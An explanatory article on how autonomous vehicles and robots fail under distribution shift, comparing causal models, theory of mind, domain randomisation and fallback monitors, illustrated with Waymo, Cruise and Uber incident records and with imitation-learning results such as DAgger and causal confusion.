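# Reliable behaviour in new environments: causal understanding and theory of mind in autonomous vehicles, robots and human-AI teams

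## What changes when a system enters a new environment

Engineers train autonomous vehicles, robots and software teammates on recorded and simulated situations, then deploy them in places with different roads, rooms and people. A system that behaved reliably in the training situations often becomes unreliable in the new ones. Researchers call any difference between training conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift. A system achieves robust generalisation if its performance stays acceptable across a stated range of such shifts.

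Two proposals for making systems reliable in new environments draw on human thinking. One is to give the machine an understanding of what causes what, so that it can predict the effects of changes it has never encountered. The other is to give it a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. Both have simpler alternatives. Comparing these approaches requires measuring how much a system's performance drops in a new environment and identifying how that environment differs from the original.

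### Policies and the loss gap

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. For example, part of a driving policy might be "slow down when the brake lights ahead come on". In many cars and robots, the policy is a neural network, which doesn't contain readable rules like this one. Some of these networks are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output movements, often with written reasoning.

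To score a policy π, choose a loss: a number for how badly each situation went, say 0 for a clean pass through a junction and 1 for an error. Let P be the distribution of situations in training (which ones occur, and how often) and Q the distribution in deployment. The expected loss L(π, P) is the average loss over situations drawn from P. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the loss in deployment into two parts:

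L(π, Q) = L(π, P) + gap(π)

The gap is the loss added by moving to the new environment. Classical learning theory mostly concerns the difference between a policy's average loss on its finite set of training examples and L(π, P). More examples from the same source shrink that difference but may leave the gap unchanged.

Suppose a car makes an error at 1% of dry junctions and 10% of wet ones. If 95% of its training junctions were dry, its expected loss in training is 1.45%. In a city where half the junctions are wet, its expected loss rises to 5.5%, a gap of about four percentage points, although neither the car nor the rules of driving have changed. Evaluating a system requires its loss in deployment as well as this gap, because a small gap does not by itself mean good performance. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points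 out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly in both environments.

### Four kinds of shift

In the wet city, familiar inputs become more or less frequent, while the right response to each stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a mechanical way to correct for it by weighting each training example by how frequent such examples are in deployment relative to training, then retraining. In the example above, each wet junction would get a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each dry one about 0.53.

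Reweighting works only if every situation in deployment had some chance of appearing in training. If the training data contains no wet junctions, their weight is infinite and there are no examples to apply it to. Zhao gives a short proof that no learning method can overcome this limit. Two worlds can produce the same training data but require opposite actions in situations missing from that data. A learner would end up with the same policy in both worlds, and that policy would be wrong in at least one of them.

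Sometimes the relation between a cue and the right action changes. A Londoner stepping off a kerb looks right first, since the nearest traffic comes from the right. In Paris, a very similar kerb calls for looking left. Reweighting does not help, because the same inputs now require a different answer. In a less obvious version of the problem, the cue was never the reason for the right action and only coincided with it. Zhao models this with a core feature that fixes the correct answer everywhere and a shortcut feature that agrees with the correct answer with probability p, which varies from place to place. If p is 95% in training, a policy that follows the shortcut errs 5% of the time there, but it errs 80% of the time where p is 20%. If p was the same in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that the shortcut is unsafe. Dive into Deep Learning describes a roadside detector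 trained partly on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, so the detector learned to rely on the texture and performed very badly in a real car.

A system can also fail in an unchanged environment, because its own actions can lead it into states absent from its training data. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded action in each situation, is prone to this problem. The recordings contain only the states the expert reached, and a good driver seldom drifts towards the kerb. A small steering error therefore takes the car into states with few recorded examples, where another error is more likely. Software that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph does not alter the next.

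*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "shift" for changes in the process that generates the interaction: how an episode starts, what the sensors deliver, how the policy runs on its hardware, how the world responds to an action, and how the reward is produced. It excludes unfamiliar states that a policy reaches through its own learning. The distinction matters for diagnosis, because an engineer who blames the environment for those states will look for the fault in the wrong place. But a broader sense that includes them suits anyone responsible for a car's behaviour, since the failure affects the passenger either way.

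Finally, the people around the system may behave differently. For example, a driver may move from a town where people wave each other in at merges to a city where nobody yields. A change in the person the system works with is a partner shift. Kirk and colleagues note that one could treat other people mathematically as part of the environment, though in practice researchers use quite different methods for them. One reason to treat people separately is that they respond to the system. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default, and who starts lending accordingly. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, so using the policy has destroyed the relation it relied on. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, likewise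 list the collective behaviour of interacting agents among the reasons historical data mislead a decision-maker.

Moving a system to a new environment usually changes several things at once. An autonomous vehicle in a new city faces new streets, weather, signs and drivers, so a vague label such as "unfamiliar city" doesn't identify which change caused a failure.

### What a claim to generalise has to state

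Dive into Deep Learning points out that if the world can change in any way, tomorrow's pictures of cats and dogs might look exactly like today's but with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped. No method could distinguish that future from one in which nothing had changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore call the goal of improving generalisation without further assumptions "inherently underspecified", and warn that improving performance in some settings could worsen it in others.

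A meaningful claim that a policy π generalises must specify a set E of environments and a tolerance τ, with L(π, e) ≤ τ for every environment e in E. The claim is false for every policy if E includes environments where right and wrong answers are swapped, and true for any competent policy if E contains only the training environment. "The car generalises" specifies neither E nor τ, so no evidence could count against it. A testable claim would be that the car makes "fewer than one needless hard stop per thousand kilometres on paved city streets below 50 km/h, day or night, in rain but not in snow".

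The condition covers every e in E, which matters because an average over E can hide one district where the car does badly. If E is vaguely defined, evidence from one part of it does not automatically apply to the rest. A policy's success with a noisy camera, for example, is no evidence that it can handle ice. Wibowo and colleagues argue that a robustness claim should specify which part of the interaction changed and whether it changed between training and use or during use.

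### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a graph of which variables influence which, with the probabilities that govern each influence. Take three variables on a road with a good deal of construction: whether the lane is closed, whether cones stand in it, and whether a human driver leaves it. Suppose that crews who close a lane put out cones, and that drivers leave because they can see the dug-up surface for themselves. Both arrows then start at the closure:

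cones ← lane closed → driver leaves the lane

Suppose the lane is closed on 10% of stretches. Cones stand on 90% of closed stretches and on 1% of open ones, where somebody forgot to remove them. Drivers leave a closed lane 95% of the time and an open lane 5% of the time. An observer would then see drivers leave the lane 87% of the time where there are cones.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take. Let a lorry shed its cones on a stretch chosen at random. The recipe for computing what follows, as Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state it, is to write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable,

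P(closed) × P(cones | closed) × P(leaves | closed),

and to delete the factor for the variable that the intervention has set. Without the middle factor, the probability that the driver leaves is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%. Seeing cones makes a departure very likely. Putting cones down does not, on this graph, make it any likelier than usual.

The result of that calculation depends on the graph. If the arrows instead run cones → lane closed → driver leaves the lane, so that placing the cones closes the lane, the model fits exactly the same observed frequencies but implies that placing cones at random makes drivers leave 87% of the time. Moving a cone would distinguish the two graphs, but watching more traffic never will.

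The case for using a causal model in a new environment assumes that a move alters a few mechanisms and leaves the others alone. If a town's crews mark closed lanes with barrels instead of cones, only P(cones | closed) has changed. A policy that learned "leave when there are cones" will drive into closed lanes there, while a policy built on the causal model needs to replace only that factor. The causal policy would still use cones as evidence of a closure, as long as closures are what put them there. Richens and Everitt treat a large class of shifts as interventions in this sense and prove a formal link between coping with them and having a causal model. They also grant that some shifts do not fit naturally, such as the arrival of variables that the model never contained. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Shift Happens* that relations which hold everywhere are not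 enough if an unrecorded factor influences both the cue and the right answer, and itself shifts between environments. The model then also has to learn some relations that are specific to each environment.

### Theory of mind

*ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind to cover beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions, both one's own and other people's. Psychologists usually test for it with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally believes the marble is still there. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is without taking into account what Sally thinks.

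Situations like Sally's are common in workshops. Suppose a mechanic leaves a wrench in the top drawer and goes to lunch, and a robot moves it to the rack. If the robot stores only the wrench's true location, it will predict that she will walk to the rack. If it also stores where she last saw the wrench, it will predict that she will open the drawer, and it can tell her beforehand that the wrench has moved. For engineering purposes, attributing a belief to someone need only mean keeping that second record and using it to predict what they will do. Whether a machine that does this understands anybody is a separate question, which road users often don't need to answer.

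Theory of mind is expected to help machines deal with new people, who often move in unfamiliar ways for familiar reasons. For example, few recordings of pedestrians will resemble a woman walking backwards into the street with one end of a mattress. Her next steps can still be predicted rather well from her goal of reaching the van across the road and the fact that she doesn't know about the car because she hasn't looked. A machine can estimate such goals by comparing how well each possible goal explains the person's movements so far. The causal argument applies here too, with beliefs and goals as the hidden causes, because the way people's actions depend on their beliefs and goals presumably varies less than their habits of movement, which differ a great deal from person to person.

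Alon and colleagues stress that trust, reputation and the risk of ostracism shape human thinking along with logic. They add that it remains unclear whether a machine could have the advantages of theory of mind without some counterpart to these pressures. A machine designed to predict purely logical reasoners will mispredict people, who are not. It may also assign high confidence to a wrong inference, for example when a self-driving car infers that a pedestrian has seen it and she has not.

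### The rival answers

More varied training needs no theory of causes or minds. Kirk and colleagues describe domain randomisation as varying a simulator so widely that the real world is more likely to fall within its range. A car that has practised with cones, barrels, barriers and bare trenches has less need to reason about any of them. The approach works best when the change is in how often different inputs occur. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) considers a traffic-signal controller whose inputs are the numbers of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volumes drift, the problem is a lack of data points, and the remedy is to add them where possible. But somebody has to choose what to vary, and varied training alone cannot prepare a system for both London and Paris, where the rules of the road differ. The system also needs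 an input that identifies the city.

Detection with fallback does not aim to make a system right everywhere. A monitor scores how unfamiliar the current input looks and, above some threshold, hands control to a person or to a simpler routine such as pulling over. Zhao argues that this differs from generalising, because a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner makes no mistakes on them but is useless. Some shifts also leave the inputs looking normal. Wibowo and colleagues construct an example in which an agent at first starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time and its camera is mirrored. It observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so a monitor that checks only the frequency of observations detects nothing unusual until the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

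The remaining answer is to shrink the set E. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, in which it is meant to work. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft text requires manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic and other road users. A company can stay within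 most of these limits by keeping its cars off certain roads and parking them when it snows. It has much less control over other road users, so even on a permitted street in dry weather, a car may encounter someone behaving in a way that never appeared in its training data.

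## How driverless cars have failed in conditions they did not expect

Most public information about recent failures of driverless cars concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that it runs cars in 15 metropolitan areas. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that it gives more than half a million rides a week and puts its injury crashes at 82% below those of comparable human drivers. The failures are therefore exceptions among a very large number of ordinary trips.

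These failures fall into two groups. In the first, a familiar cue is no longer a reliable guide, as when lane markings lead into a closed lane or a traffic light goes dark. In the second, the right action depends on the intention of another person, such as a police officer holding back traffic. Causal models are most promising for the first group, and theory of mind for the second. But neither would help much if the fault lay elsewhere in the software, and public records often don't show where it lay.

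On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. With each change it disregarded her earlier movements, so it could not recognise her simple intention to cross the road. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Arizona then suspended Uber's permission to test.

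On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, which is normally sensible after a minor collision but here dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

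The most detailed public explanations of Waymo's failures are the recall reports that the company writes and files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. These recalls seldom send a car to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and can send them new software. In its reports on freeway construction, floods and school buses, Waymo left the standard form's field for the cause of the defect empty, although it gave partial explanations elsewhere on the form.

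### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into construction zones. Waymo lists thirteen events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, which included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and SFist (2026) reported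 that the suspension covered several cities.

Lane markings normally show a driver where to go. In a work zone, the markings often remain, but signs and cones override them. Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on what the software had learned. If closures were rare in its training, more examples might be enough. If it had learned to rely on a cue associated with open lanes that also appears in closed ones, it would need training that separates the cue from whether the lane is open. Waymo's report does not contain enough detail to show which was the case.

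According to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition of closures would address the first fault, but a car that recognises a closure and enters it anyway to avoid another hazard needs to rank dangers differently, and practice at spotting cones would not teach it to do that. Waymo did not specify which of the seven cars had which fault.

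On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The new software addressed both faults and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to allow more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. Knowing in advance where crews will be working helps considerably and does not require a car to understand cones, but it does not help with unannounced closures.

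Waymo said in the same report that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Sataua writes that freeway rides gradually returned in late July.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Three more incidents followed on 9 November. Two days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective steps Waymo took after May.

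The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and it has set no timetable.

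On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, number 26E086, which Rivers reports covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. There was still no software remedy on 30 November, and for now Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The company attributes the defect to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. "Unusual circumstances" does not explain why cars with the June software still drove into closed lanes.

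It is hard to judge from these events whether the June software helped. Waymo listed thirteen events over 38 days in the spring and eleven over 40 days in the autumn, but these counts leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly. Waymo also kept its cars off some freeways for part of the spring. A larger fleet that drove more on freeways could make the same number of errors at a lower rate. The autumn events do show that the cars met kinds of closure that the remedy did not cover, even though the covered and uncovered closures were all "freeway construction zones".

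The events also clustered, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same cones. Human drivers also sometimes follow each other into a closed lane, but they do not share one driving policy. A low average error rate is less reassuring for a crew working behind the cones if several cars make the same error in quick succession.

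### Flooded roads, dark signals and glare

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit that was flooded too deeply to cross. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars tended to slow but not stop for a lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

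Much as on the closed freeways, an open lane no longer meant that the car could proceed. This time the software detected the feature that mattered, which is often proposed as the safeguard for unfamiliar conditions, but it slowed the car when it should have stopped it. Waymo has not published the reason for this response.

Waymo's interim remedy was to shrink the cars' operational design domain. On the day of the event, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. A company can impose such limits quickly, without understanding the fault, but it has to predict where water will collect, and the limits can greatly reduce service. SFist reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo stopped all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and trouble with cars driving into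 flooded areas.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. A number of Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm what is around them, and the company said a spike in these requests had caused delays.

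The cars had a correct rule for dark signals, so by Waymo's account the signals themselves were not the main difficulty. Dark signals had become more frequent, which is nearly pure covariate shift, with the complication that they occurred all over the city at the same time. An engineer who tested the cars at one dark junction after another could have found nothing wrong, because the weak point was a queue that the whole fleet shared.

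Poor visibility reduces what a car's cameras record, even though the road and its rules stay the same. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. The agency acted after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect. The crashes alone do not show whether the software failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or detected it and kept driving, as the Waymo did at the flood.

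### Officers directing traffic

The day after the Burlingame closure, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give people further up the road time to remove debris or clear an accident. The Waymo tried to get past, driving briefly onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

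Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and was confused by the first one. But an officer who swerves across the road with lights flashing plainly does not want to be overtaken, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind. This is one driver's recollection, but it illustrates how theory of mind is supposed to help in a new place, since the officer's purpose was easy to guess even though the movement was unfamiliar.

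A fixed rule for this situation would be hard to write. "Never pass a police car with its lights on" would have kept the Waymo behind the police car on Interstate 280, but it would also leave a car stranded behind an officer who had parked on the shoulder to help a motorist. The lights are the same in both cases, but the officer wants other drivers to do different things. The zigzag is good evidence of what the officer on Interstate 280 wanted.

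No public information establishes whether the Waymo's software recognised the patrol cars, predicted their movements correctly, or gave some other consideration more weight, so the incident doesn't show that the car failed because it lacked a theory of mind. Waymo's June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but the company said this improvement applied when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It is unknown whether that limit mattered on Interstate 280. The incident is a partner shift in the sense that people on the road behaved in a way that is rare in ordinary traffic, and it contributed to the DMV's order.

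Waymo filed a further recall on 19 November, after a collision, to cover intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already completed the software fix on 6 November.

An officer's signal to stop normally still applies when a lorry passes between the officer and the car. To keep obeying it, a system has to store the officer's last signal, just as the workshop robot in the previous section had to store where the mechanic last saw her wrench. This may require little more than memory. News reports do not explain what the car's software did with the instruction once the officer was out of view, so it is too early to conclude that the collision happened because the software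 lost the instruction. Hogan raises a harder problem that memory would not solve, which is that the person waving a car through a red light may not be an officer.

### A hidden child

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo driverless car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, this happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations.

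This case fits neither group well. No cue had changed its meaning, and the car could hardly infer the intention of a child hidden behind the SUV. But a careful driver could infer from the hour, the crossing guard and the parked cars that a child on the way to school might appear, and would slow down before seeing one. The collision alone does not prove that the software failed. Any finding of fault would depend on how much the car slowed before it detected the child, and on whether a human driver would have avoided the collision.

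### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive on too early. The first event Waymo identified was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on while the stop arm was still out. By 14 November, police had issued 12 citations that the company linked to the behaviour, though there were no collisions.

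NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. The software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a Waymo waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path.

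The car had something resembling a model of other people's intentions, and a change to that model led to the violations. The bus driver wanted everyone to stay where they were. Waymo did not disclose whether the new prediction method was more accurate overall, but a method can improve on average and still be wrong in the situation where another part of the software depends on it most.

The case also tests the definition of distribution shift. Waymo had changed its own software, while the buses and the law had stayed the same, so Wibowo and colleagues would presumably not count it as a shift in the environment. But part of a system can receive unfamiliar inputs even on a familiar street. After the change, the features for priority vehicles received different predictions and sent cars past stopped school buses, which they had not done with the old predictions.

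To address the problem, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. It did not describe any correction to the cars' predictions. Overriding the inferred intention seems a sound choice for a law this clear, because a car that always waits for the stop arm does not need to know what the bus driver intends.

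The NTSB is investigating a January 2026 incident in which Waymo vehicles illegally passed a stopped school bus, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars, to review whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete.

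Waymo's software update may have helped even though most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The first known incident came only eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. Because the cars drove so much more after the update, most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March.

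The later incidents may also have a different cause. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed correctly and then set off too soon. In a letter about its first investigation, NHTSA asked about a broader set of events, including cars that pass a bus while it is still preparing to load or unload, for example as the stop arm begins to extend. To avoid that, a car has to anticipate what the bus is about to do, because a rule about waiting for an extended arm applies too late. NHTSA's query will examine what caused the incidents after the fix, but until the agency publishes its findings, it is unknown whether errors in predicting intentions caused them again.

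## How learning from demonstrations picks up the wrong cause

Public records contain little about how Waymo trained the software that drove into closed lanes. Researchers know much more about the failures of behaviour cloning, a common way to train cars and robots, because they can reproduce those failures in simulators.

To clone a driver's behaviour, an engineer records the view from the car in each frame, o, together with the driver's action, a, such as the steering angle and the pressure on the brake. A neural network π receives the recorded views and outputs an action for each. A loss function ℓ measures how far each output is from what the driver did, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all N frames:

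(1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

The engineer then checks the network on recorded frames held back from training. If the error is low, the network can drive.

This is attractive because nobody has to define good driving mathematically or let a half-trained network drive on a road. But the formula treats the frames as unrelated, although when the network is driving, each action changes what the camera sees next. It also favours any input that helps to predict the driver's action, whether or not the driver acted because of it.

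### Small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and the task lasts T steps. A program that labels photographs with the same error rate would make εT mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy can do much worse, because the bound on its extra cost grows with the square of the length of the task:

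J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and π* is the expert.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss grows with the square of the task's length. It assumes that the policy never recovers from its first error. That error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is therefore roughly εT²/2 when εT is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, a policy would lose 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, while the photograph program's expected mistakes would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

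In many tasks the loss grows more slowly, since a car that drifts a little can often return to its path. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the loss does grow this fast.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the examples that the expert's own driving never provides. The first policy learns from the expert's recordings as usual. It then drives, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The engineer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

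J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

where O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The error rate ε now refers to situations that the learned policies reached, and is the lowest average error that any one policy of the chosen type could achieve on them. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back into the lane within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no other algorithm can escape this worst case, even if it can question the expert.

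Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in closed loop, where the policy's actions change what happens next, using a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of getting back from the edge. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 frames per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained by plain cloning often got stuck right up against obstacles. The expert program it copied always jumped well before an obstacle, so it had never been in that position.

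Continuous control, such as steering by any angle, can be harder still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in continuous control can compound exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. The paper therefore studies changing how the expert's data is collected and how the policy acts, for example by having it commit to several actions at a time. When the actions come from a short list, compounding appears milder, and Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that a different loss function may remove the extra error that comes with longer tasks.

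### A policy that is 98% accurate and never brakes

A policy can also match the expert on nearly every recorded frame for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) called this causal confusion. The policy relies on something that correlates with the right action but does not cause it.

For example, two networks might learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks reproduce the recorded driving well, but on the road the second drives better, even though it has less information. The first does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

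A policy that ignores the road can match a recording of expert driving better than one that responds to it. In an invented example, the recording has 1,000 frames, and the expert brakes ten times for ten frames each. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action is wrong for one frame each time the expert starts or stops braking. It makes 20 errors, so it is 98% accurate on the recording. A policy that never brakes is 90% accurate. A policy that responds to the road but gets 30 frames wrong is 97% accurate, so an engineer who chose by accuracy would reject it in favour of the one that repeats the last action.

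The 98% figure comes from an open-loop test, which compares the policy's predictions with a recording. In every frame, the policy receives the expert's last action from the recording, whatever the policy itself would have done. In closed loop, it receives its own last action. The car sets off without braking, so this policy repeats "don't brake" in every later frame and drives exactly like the policy with 90% accuracy.

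More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the action would change in the same share of frames. Doubling the camera's frame rate would make the shortcut look better, because the same drive would have 2,000 frames and still only 20 changes, raising the accuracy to 99%. Ross and Bagnell's bound gives no useful limit here, because with an error rate of 2% over 1,000 frames it allows an extra cost of 20,000, twenty times the worst possible total.

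The car in this example fails at the first pedestrian, without having to drift anywhere unusual. In the recording, a pedestrian in the road made the driver brake in one frame and again in the next, so the earlier braking was good evidence that someone was there. Once the policy drives, it sets the earlier action itself, as the lorry set the cones in the cones example, so the action is no longer evidence of a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that a learner can predict the expert's actions correctly under all such interventions only if it has the right graph of what causes them.

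Experiments on five standard control tasks tested the effect by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In three Atari games, this action was drawn as a number on the screen. All the networks had nearly zero error on held-out expert frames. But when the networks played the games, adding the number lowered the average score from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro. In Pong, the network with the number scored worse despite having the lower error on the expert's frames.

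De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it went about half as far as the other network and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the distances.

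De Haan and colleagues proposed using interventions to find the true causes. If the input has n separate factors, each may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to imitate the expert using randomly chosen sets of factors, with the rest hidden. To find the right set, they either asked the expert what to do in situations where the policies for different sets disagreed most, or ran those policies and recorded the total reward. The Atari games had 30 factors, and therefore more than a billion possible sets, so the researchers used regression to estimate how much each factor contributed instead of trying every set.

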